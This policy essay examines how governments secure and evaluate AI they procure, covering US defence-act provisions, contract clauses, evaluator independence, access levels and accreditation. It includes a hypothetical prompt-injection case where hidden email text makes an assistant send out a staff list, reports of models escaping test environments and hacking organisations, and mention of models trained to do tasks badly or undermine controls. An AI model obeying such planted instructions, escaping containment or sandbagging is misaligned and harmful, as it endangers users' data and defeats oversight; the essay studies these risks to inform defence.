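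The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. Contractors that handle those systems would need protections like those for national security systems, which are government systems used for intelligence, military or similar work.

Section 1513 is also meant to limit the burden on contractors. Requirements should fit the particular technology and what the contractor does with it, so a company that only stores a model would not face the same rules as the one that trained it. The department must consider the costs and benefits of each requirement, and weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security gained. That is sensible, but it also gives officials who want fast adoption a legal argument against almost any expensive control.

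The department must amend DFARS, its supplement to the federal procurement rules, or take similar action to make contractors follow the framework. It must also, as far as feasible, build the framework onto existing programmes such as CMMC. Freshfields concluded from this that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC, but seven months after the act became law, the department suspended the part of CMMC that would have brought in outside assessors. An AI framework built on what remains would rely mostly on companies to vouch for their own compliance.

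It may also take years. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. CMMC grew out of the defence act for fiscal 2020 and began to appear in contracts only in November 2025. At that pace, the AI requirements would arrive around the end of 2031.

Section 1512 is more urgent and deals more directly with how a model behaves. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days, also until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, as well as leaks, tampering and attempts to copy a model by questioning it. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

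Section 1512 also requires the department to report to the congressional armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess the department's current practices, find gaps, and cover staff use of unauthorised AI, including models from hostile countries. It must also recommend changes and identify any further powers or money the department needs. The department does not have to publish this report or the update on section 1513, so outsiders could remain unaware of the gaps even if it met both deadlines.

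The two sections suggest that Congress did not see controls as a complete substitute for tests. Section 1513 lists the software for evaluating a model's trustworthiness among the things contractors must protect, though it does not require anyone to run it. Another part of the act calls for guidelines on evaluating the models themselves.

### Contract terms in place of tests

A contract can deal with risks that no test of today's model would detect, such as a vendor shutting off the service during a war. NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to guard against this with contract clauses. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the requirement that no company or adversary be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system.

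An agency could meet that requirement by keeping a copy of the weights on its own servers, with no connection the vendor could use. Its staff would install updates only after approving them. A security engineer could check this arrangement in an afternoon or two, and the result would stay valid until somebody changed the network.

The arrangement also slows repairs, because a vendor that can't alter the system can't quickly fix it. If the developer discovers that a model obeys a new kind of hidden instruction, the agency may go on running the faulty version until its own staff approve a replacement. They would have to test the replacement to approve it responsibly. NSPM-11 requires both the clauses and testing for security and reliability.

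Other contract rules do not depend on test results. According to Freshfields, the fiscal 2026 defence act bars contractors from using AI from DeepSeek, or from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in their work for defence and intelligence agencies. GLM-5.2 would fall under that ban even if it resisted every attack in CAISI's tests. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, so a supplier could lose its contract even if its model were excellent.

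The Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which grew out of their dispute over contract terms, also focused on the company's influence over its models. An appeals court upheld one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, an argument that required no test result. In August, a California court had ruled against the other designation, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

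Supporters of controls are right that a good test result could not have answered the government's worry, since a model that passes today might behave differently after its developer changes it. But a developer influences a model most during training, before any customer receives it. If training had taught a model to refuse certain military tasks, or to do them badly, a clause against later changes would leave the problem in place, and the agency would have to test the model to find it.

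The two court rulings also show how easily a judgement about a supplier can get mixed up with a political dispute. A contract clause that applies to every vendor and that an engineer can verify is a much better basis for a standard than a designation of one company.

### When every control works and the model is wrong

Suppose an agency gives its staff an AI assistant that reads and sends email and runs on a certified service. An outsider sends an official a message with an instruction in invisible text to find the latest staff list and send it to a given address. The assistant sends the list, even though every control worked. The official had logged in properly, the service encrypted the message, the assistant used only the mailbox it needed for its job, and the log recorded the whole theft.

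Bad advice is even harder for security controls to address. If a chatbot wrongly tells a thousand people that they don't qualify for a benefit, no one has broken into a system. The provider may not even have to report the error, because FedRAMP defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or probably affects, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The wrong advice probably would not meet that definition, though the stolen staff list would.

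Supporters of controls have a good reply about the email. They would say that the agency gave the assistant too much power and that no test would have made that safe. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 malicious messages a year and obeys 1% of them, so ten attacks succeed. A model that obeyed only 0.1% would reduce the number to one. If the assistant could only draft messages and a person had to press "send", no file would leave by email without a person's approval, even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction.

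That restriction is worth more than a better score, and it would still hold after the next update. But it also takes away part of what the agency paid for, because somebody has to read the drafts carefully. Rojas at the Agriculture Department has called keeping a person in the loop untenable with his current staff. An agency that wants its agents to act alone must leave them some power to do harm, so it needs to know how often they misuse that power.

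The case for controls and contracts over test scores is much weaker when a chatbot gives advice, because its answers are the product and the agency can't withhold them. The agency can limit the chatbot to approved documents, keep logs and require the vendor to fix errors. But it will learn about the errors only if someone evaluates the chatbot by comparing a sample of its answers with the actual rules.

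Controls need testing too. During the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from the closed environments where their developers were testing them and hacked real organisations and websites. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that experts blamed missing controls, including tools to monitor the models from outside. This supports the call for better controls, but it also means that an engineer checking a permission has to consider whether the AI could find a way around it, which is not a concern with payroll software.

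CISA, the NSA and CAISSI responded in October with voluntary guidance recommending both controls and independent testing. It covers developers' test environments, not the systems government agencies run, but much of the advice would suit an agency that uses AI agents. The three bodies advise developers to restrict what a model can reach and to look for hidden channels through which agents might leave each other notes. They also advise having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, and not depending only on other AI systems to watch a model. Finally, they recommend rules for when to shut down a test, and involving executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

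Monitoring AI models without using other AI may be difficult. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

The agencies also want developers to work more with "independent, external auditors". Johnson reports that critics have argued OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the companies don't work with more established cybersecurity firms. Such a firm would probably be better at judging how well a test environment contains a model, but it may know much less about the model itself.

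## Can evaluators be independent?

Telling developers to use "independent, external auditors" leaves open what makes an auditor independent. The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's own work, cites an auditing definition with two parts. Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would not conclude that the auditor's judgement had been compromised. Nobody can inspect an auditor's mind, so a government that wants to rely on AI evaluators has to judge them by the arrangements they work under.

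### Five things to check

The Evaluation Cooperation Group, which brings together the evaluation offices of development banks, has a template for assessing independence through questions an outsider can answer. It covers who controls the evaluators' money, who hires, fires and pays their head, and whether anyone outside their office can overrule a report. An AI evaluator also needs access to a product that its maker keeps secret. An outsider should therefore check five things: who pays the evaluator, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who grants access and can withdraw it, who chooses the tests, and who decides what to publish.

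An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another. METR runs on donations, so no developer can cut its staff's pay. But developers have given it access to their models and the tokens (the units of text they charge for) that it uses in tests, and they could stop providing either.

When Scale AI announced its 2025 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, it said developers could test their models with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Even if Scale's tests were faultless, developers could show the government only the favorable results.

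### What AEF-1 requires

*AEF-1* is the main written standard for independent AI evaluation. Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote it in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, so the same firm could meet them in one evaluation and fail to in a later one.

An evaluator needs enough technical access to assess the characteristics it reports on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines this as at least being able to ask the model any question, and ideally also seeing its internal workings. The access needed depends on the claim. Checking whether a chatbot answers questions about travel rules correctly takes less access than checking whether a model hides its capabilities.

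The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore, repeat its tests and follow up surprising results, and enough time for a thorough assessment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AEF-1 also requires analytic autonomy, meaning the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The evaluator must be open about its methods so that readers can judge them. Finally, the standard covers personal conflicts of interest. Anyone who directly holds shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

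An agency could copy most of these conditions into a contract now. Shareholdings and the number of days can be checked against records, but someone who knows the field would have to judge whether access is "sufficient" and computing power "adequate". The rule on shares also wouldn't cover an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company next year.

### Who controls the equipment

Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They ask whether an evaluator can get that access on its own terms and keep it. Their framework, PAAI, has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

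Power has two parts. Design authority is control over which harms to test for, which tasks to set and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Access covers terms such as who is eligible, how long access lasts and what limits apply to publishing. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting where the model will be used. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and continue testing without anyone else's approval.

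The researchers applied the framework to African AI evaluation projects from between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers rated each project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. To check whether a shortage of money in Africa alone explained the results, they also classified what each of ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint tests.

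African evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura to test models in African languages. It was rated partly independent because it had to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial services, partly on free credits from OpenAI. Only two projects were rated highly independent. Both controlled the design and the infrastructure, and both used modest resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, which a foundation grant paid for, and a South African team used university hardware and some rented cloud computing.

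The joint tests showed a similar split among mostly rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 test of AI agents, but there is no published record of it running a model. There is also no record of Canada running one in any of the exercises, so national income can't be the whole explanation.

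Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so their main finding, that control of the infrastructure matters, was to be expected, as they acknowledge. They worked only from public documents, which may leave things out. Canada may also have chosen its role. None of the 12 projects had a documented chance to test an unreleased model or look inside a proprietary one, so even a "high" rating is weak evidence about testing a frontier model before release.

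The distinction is still useful to an agency. Suppose a benefits office writes 500 good questions about its own rules and runs them on a trial account from the vendor. The office has only design authority. The vendor can close the account, change the model partway through the test, or read the questions.

Even a public auditor can be hampered when an agency depends on a vendor for data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency could not supply it completely, credibly or on time, and later audits suffered.

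### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is much better evidence on the effects of who appoints and pays the evaluator, though it comes from audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private firm to audit them every year.

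The researchers randomly picked 233 of the 473 plants in the sample for a new system, in which each plant got an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers then went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't, and plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old results came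 largely from the incentives, and that the auditors didn't need to be replaced with more honest ones.

When a developer chooses and pays an AI evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

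The back-check might work even better for AI, because a developer can freeze a model so that a second team tests exactly the same version, whereas smoke changes by the hour. But the engineers in Gujarat could enter a plant because a regulator backed them, while a second AI evaluator needs the developer's permission, just as the first did. The engineers could also compare their readings with a legal limit, and most AI risks have no such limit.

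The small size of the field is another difficulty. Random assignment breaks up cosy relationships when there are hundreds of plants and a large pool of auditors. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and its evaluators often come from the same social and professional circles as the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite other researchers' worry about an ideological "monoculture". Choosing at random among three firms whose staff all know one another and the developer would change much less.

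The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which change produced the results. A government that copied only the central payment, without the back-checks, might not get the same results.

The most important difference is who might want a false result. The reforms protected auditors from the plants and gave the state more control, which helps if the state wants the truth. An administration eager for agencies to adopt AI could use central assignment to choose lenient evaluators. Assigning evaluators by a real lottery would reduce that danger, and so would having a body outside the administration run the lottery.

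### Where the money could come from

Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, propose such a body. The law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund, part of which would be set aside for repeating tests. One institution would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would choose, assign and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would have any say in running the fund. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

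Koivula and Tlaie also want a common fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. They propose that the Frontier Model Forum recruit the first members and provide the first money. The fund could start without a new law, but its founding donor would be the developers' own industry body, and a company that resented a report might stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Its trust began with $130 million for six years and is legally separate from Meta, but it still relies on Meta for more money.

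Illinois law goes furthest in requiring independence. From 2028, large frontier developers there must be audited every year by people who are "financially independent" of them, according to Kalkar and colleagues' survey of state laws. The effect will depend largely on how officials interpret "financially independent", because an auditor may own no shares in a developer but still rely on its fees for income.

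### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Money matters less if the evaluator can't see what it needs to see. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, commits those who sign it to give independent external evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. It calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. (These describe what an evaluator can see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far to trust an audit.)

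At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator gets only basic documents, puts questions to the model and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. This is enough to find many dangerous skills and ways around the safeguards, especially if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse. It is also better than waiting for the public release, when filters may hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep the sample too small. But an evaluator who sees only answers can easily misjudge why the model gave them.

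AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, and may train the model further on her own examples. Suppose a model writes the crucial step of an attack once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, she can calculate how likely the model was to write that step even if it never appears. Further training can bring out skills that the model has but normally refuses to use. The developer also explains more about its training methods, its safeguards and the results of its own tests.

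With AL3 (white-box) access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights, the training data, the activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and the reasons for design choices. It can trace a behaviour to its source and search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access probably gives the most accurate picture of the risks.

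They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than the last, and AL3 for sudden leaps in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result. They treat the length of access before release separately, with arrangements ranging from none to more than 20 working days.

The Code describes appropriate access as best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, and Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could comply with the Code by offering black-box access as "best practice", which is a weak standard for a model that a government wants to put on a classified network.

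EU regulators may get more access than private evaluators do. The AI Act lets the European Commission examine models itself, and the draft detailed rules would give it access to the weights, the servers that run the model, and whatever the developer's own employees can reach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the draft in April, partly because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may see. A legal right to this access would remove the developer's power to refuse, which no private evaluator can do by itself.

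### What developers risk by opening up

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, set out the security risks of wider access in a matrix. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. They rated each kind of access against each kind of harm. These are some of the ratings:

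| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Reach the computers that run it | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

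"High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Access that allows changes to a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could leave a hidden fault that affects every later user. Asking the model questions is among the safest kinds of access, but it rates high for bypassing safeguards. That risk is unavoidable because evaluators often need to try to bypass the safeguards as part of their job.

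The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. In one of their examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. But Meta had given out copies of the weights, and an evaluator can study weights without receiving a copy.

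Most of the precautions Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary good security. Evaluators could work in an environment that blocks exports and logs each session. Their passwords would expire automatically when the work ended. Contracts would require them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach, and would protect honest researchers from being sued. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts also called for legal protection.

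These measures make wider access much easier to defend, but they also affect evaluators' independence. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, so the company being evaluated would build and run the environment where the evaluation takes place. They also suggest that the developer review the pattern of the evaluator's questions to catch anyone trying to copy the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it would also show the developer what is in the test.

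### Testing without showing the questions

Evaluators have secrets too, chiefly their test questions, which a developer could use for training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most research on access has focused on the developer's security and often overlooked the evaluator's.

OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, has tried to protect both the evaluator and the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini without revealing its prompts to Google or seeing Google's secrets. Each side could hide only agreed parts of its code from the other. Hardware attestation, in which a chip confirms which software is running on it, let each side check that the other was running the agreed program.

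This is a big improvement on the usual arrangement, where evaluators send their prompts to the developer's servers as plain text. A security agency could use the same method to test a model on classified questions without showing them to the company. But Google remained part of the chain of trust, and the pilot could not verify everything. Charnock and colleagues also warn that such tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale. The method still requires the developer to agree to take part.

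### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators would rather work inside the developer's offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. An outsider who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, but the incidents of summer 2026, in which models escaped from their developers' test environments, support its argument.

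In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to look for models that try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

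NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion about access, though he praises OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily.

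The pilots are still more informative than a week of questions from outside. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI restricts its access, readers can at least learn about it. But OpenAI has much the same control as before over who comes in and for how long. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

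### Three kinds of evaluator compared

The same five checks give different results for the NSA, CAISSI and a private evaluator:

| | Security agency (NSA) | Civilian institute (CAISSI) | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Federal government | Federal government | Donors, government or the developers it tests |
| Who appoints and dismisses its head? | The president, with Senate approval for the appointment | The Commerce Department; the White House has stepped in | Its own board or owners |
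| Who grants access to unreleased models? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the tests? | The NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | The institute, within tasks set by the commerce secretary | The evaluator, often after negotiation with the developer |
| Who decides on publication? | Government; the benchmark is secret | The institute, unless the White House intervenes | Whoever the contract names, often the developer |

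None of the three is fully independent. The two public bodies don't need a developer's money, but politicians can replace their leaders and withhold their findings. Their broad purposes can also be political. NIST says that the centre's work in the international network of institutes aims partly to "reflect American values". A private evaluator is less exposed to White House influence but usually has closer ties to the developer.

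All three depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model. Moving the work from a private firm to a public institute does not remove this dependence unless the law also gives the institute a right of access. Agencies have some leverage as customers. Their contracts could require the developer to keep an evaluator's access open for a fixed period, regardless of what the evaluator last reported.

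Evaluators have different weaknesses, which is also a reason to use more than one. If CAISI and a donor-funded non-profit get the same result, neither White House pressure nor a developer's fees can easily explain it. But the developer could still have misled both by giving them the same unrepresentative version of the model.

Evaluators should keep some details of their work private. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises them to report uncertainty and limitations but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model or would invalidate the test. The evaluator should decide what to withhold, because a developer could hide any embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall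 result and its limits. They would also let an evaluator formally conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer would gain less by withholding documents.

### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could run the Gujarat experiment on AI. Developers would freeze several models and list the safety claims they make about each one. The researchers would randomly assign each claim to an evaluator picked and paid by either the developer or a central fund. All evaluators would have the same access and time, and another team would repeat a random fifth of the tests without knowing who had paid for them. A few developers could supply enough claims for a useful sample.

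If the centrally paid evaluators reported worse results and the repeat tests agreed with them, the case for a common fund would be very strong. If there was no difference, concern for their reputations might already be keeping evaluators independent enough, and governments could spend the money on better tests. The experiment's main weakness is that everyone would know about it and might behave unusually well.

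A different comparison would show how much access matters. One team would test a model from outside, a second would work inside the company, and both would write down their conclusions before talking. OpenAI's pilots could provide a rough first version of this comparison if the embedded teams publish enough. But OpenAI chose the partners and the topics, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence.

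Evaluators could also keep a public record of each access request, the developer's response, and whether their previous report on that developer was unfavourable. A few refusals soon after unfavourable reports would suggest that developers were punishing criticism. A record without such refusals would be harder to interpret, because an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its reports to avoid being refused.

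For the public bodies, evidence is missing about what happens to findings between the test and the published report. GAO could have auditors with security clearances compare the NSA's and CAISI's original findings with what agencies and the public received, and tell Congress how often important findings were left out.

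## Does accreditation show competence?

An independent evaluator can still do bad work. It can ask the wrong questions, misread the answers or overlook a bug in its own software, and an agency that lacks the staff to test a model probably can't catch these mistakes. The usual remedy is accreditation, an authoritative body's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent. Accreditation works well for laboratories that test drinking water and blood samples. Accrediting AI evaluators is harder, mainly because nobody has settled what a correct test result looks like.

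### How a laboratory earns accreditation

A laboratory applies for accreditation for a narrow scope, such as measuring lead in drinking water by one particular method. Being accredited for lead is therefore not evidence that it can test for bacteria. The accreditation body reads the laboratory's procedures, equipment records and staff qualifications, then sends assessors who know the method to watch the staff carry out a test. In Britain, the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to assess technical competence and impartiality in this way.

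Watching a test shows whether the staff follow the method, but not whether they get the right answer. Accreditation bodies therefore also use proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same item without knowing its true value. The organiser often scores each laboratory as z = (x − X)/σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers normal. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score above 3 or below −3 means something has gone wrong. For example, if a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5 and has to find out why.

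Accreditation has to be kept up. Assessors come back at least every two years and reassess the whole scope within five. If the quality of the work has fallen, the accreditation body can narrow the scope, suspend the accreditation or withdraw it.

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations in this area, publish different standards for different kinds of body:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
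|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Impartiality, skilled assessors, and how to grant, monitor and withdraw accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Sound methods, equipment, trained staff and stated uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competent and consistent professional judgement |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | How to decide that a product or service meets its requirements |
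| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Impartial audits by people who understand AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that build or use AI | Policies, responsibilities and risk management |

ISO/IEC 17025 would be the best fit for an organisation that tests AI models, and such an organisation could already meet its record-keeping rules. But the standard also requires a laboratory to show that its method suits the purpose and to estimate the uncertainty of its results. No reference model has a true attack success rate that everyone accepts, so there would be no reference value for calculating a laboratory's z-score, which measures how far its result is from that value.

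### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The AI certificate an agency is most likely to find on a supplier's website is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and improves its management of AI, including governance and risk, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). The council began accrediting certifiers for the standard in February 2025, using a near-final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes ISO/IEC 42006 as adding AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems.

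BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. In November 2025, it announced that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for this work (BSI, 2025). UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, called such accreditation "a ground-breaking step in building confidence" in the use of AI.

Accreditation should give only limited confidence in a company's AI. An auditor checks that the company assesses the risks of its AI, puts somebody in charge of them and corrects failures. A company could do all this and still sell a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong, if it had measured the error rate and a manager had accepted it. UKAS checks BSI, BSI checks the company's management, and the company checks the model, so UKAS and BSI can both do their jobs properly without testing the model themselves.

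The certificate has some value, because a supplier with no process for handling faults will probably be slow to fix them. A supplier that has one should also have test records the agency can ask to see.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union has the most experience of giving private certifiers a legal role. Under its AI Act, member states designate certifiers, called notified bodies, to assess high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A certifier applies to a national authority, normally with an accreditation certificate. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the certifier has no certificate.

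Notified bodies will assess only some of the high-risk AI systems that governments use. Software that helps decide who gets a public benefit counts as high-risk, but its provider may assess it without an outsider. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require a notified body, and a provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards can avoid using one. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Notified bodies do not assess frontier models themselves, which the Commission's AI Office supervises.

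None of this will have much effect soon. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that would apply them. The delay was reasonable, since a notified body can't certify much without a standard to certify against. But it also means the EU will have little evidence before 2028 on whether the arrangement works for AI.

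Some evidence from medical devices suggests that accreditation does not reliably show competence. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for that use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The French authorities found the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

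TÜV Rheinland had mainly assessed PIP's quality management, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read a manufacturer's records, though it had to act if it saw evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since required unannounced audits of such manufacturers. A dishonest AI developer could deceive an auditor more easily than PIP did, because it can swap the model the auditor sees for another one without moving any physical material.

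### Assessors in American government programmes

Cryptographic modules avoid PIP's problem because an accredited laboratory tests the product. The laboratory is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, and individual testers must also pass an exam. There are only about 20 such laboratories, but the worst delays in 2023 and 2024 came after testing. Vendors often waited more than a year for government reviewers to process a laboratory's report, and NIST began issuing shorter, interim validations to reduce the queue. An AI scheme could easily develop the same queue if NIST's own AI testing centre, which is small, reviewed every accredited evaluator's report.

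Accredited laboratories can also miss a serious defect in a well-understood product. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, published in 2017 by researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that a widely used code library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. To save time, the library picked its secret prime numbers from a small, predictable family. The keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, but an attacker with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one. Devices with the flaw had passed validation under NIST's scheme and under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

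The laboratories may have been careful and still missed the flaw. The keys worked, so a test of whether they worked would not have found it. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a method, but even an excellent laboratory may miss a fault that the method isn't designed to detect. AI evaluators face this problem more often because their methods are newer and there are many more possible faults.

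FedRAMP's assessors judge security arrangements, so they have traditionally needed accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. A2LA, a private accreditation body, assessed these firms. By 2025 around 40 of them were serving a programme with some 500 authorised cloud services, and that number of firms seems to have been roughly enough.

CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for its contractors, had far too few assessors. A private non-profit, the Cyber AB, started building a supply of them in 2020. Each firm had to pass a government assessment of its own security before assessing others. It then had 27 months to gain accreditation, so a contractor could be certified by a firm that was not yet accredited. In its 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated that about 76,600 organisations would need a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, which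 lasts three years. At the end of 2025 there were still fewer than 100 assessment firms, so each would have had to complete more than 250 assessments a year to meet that need.

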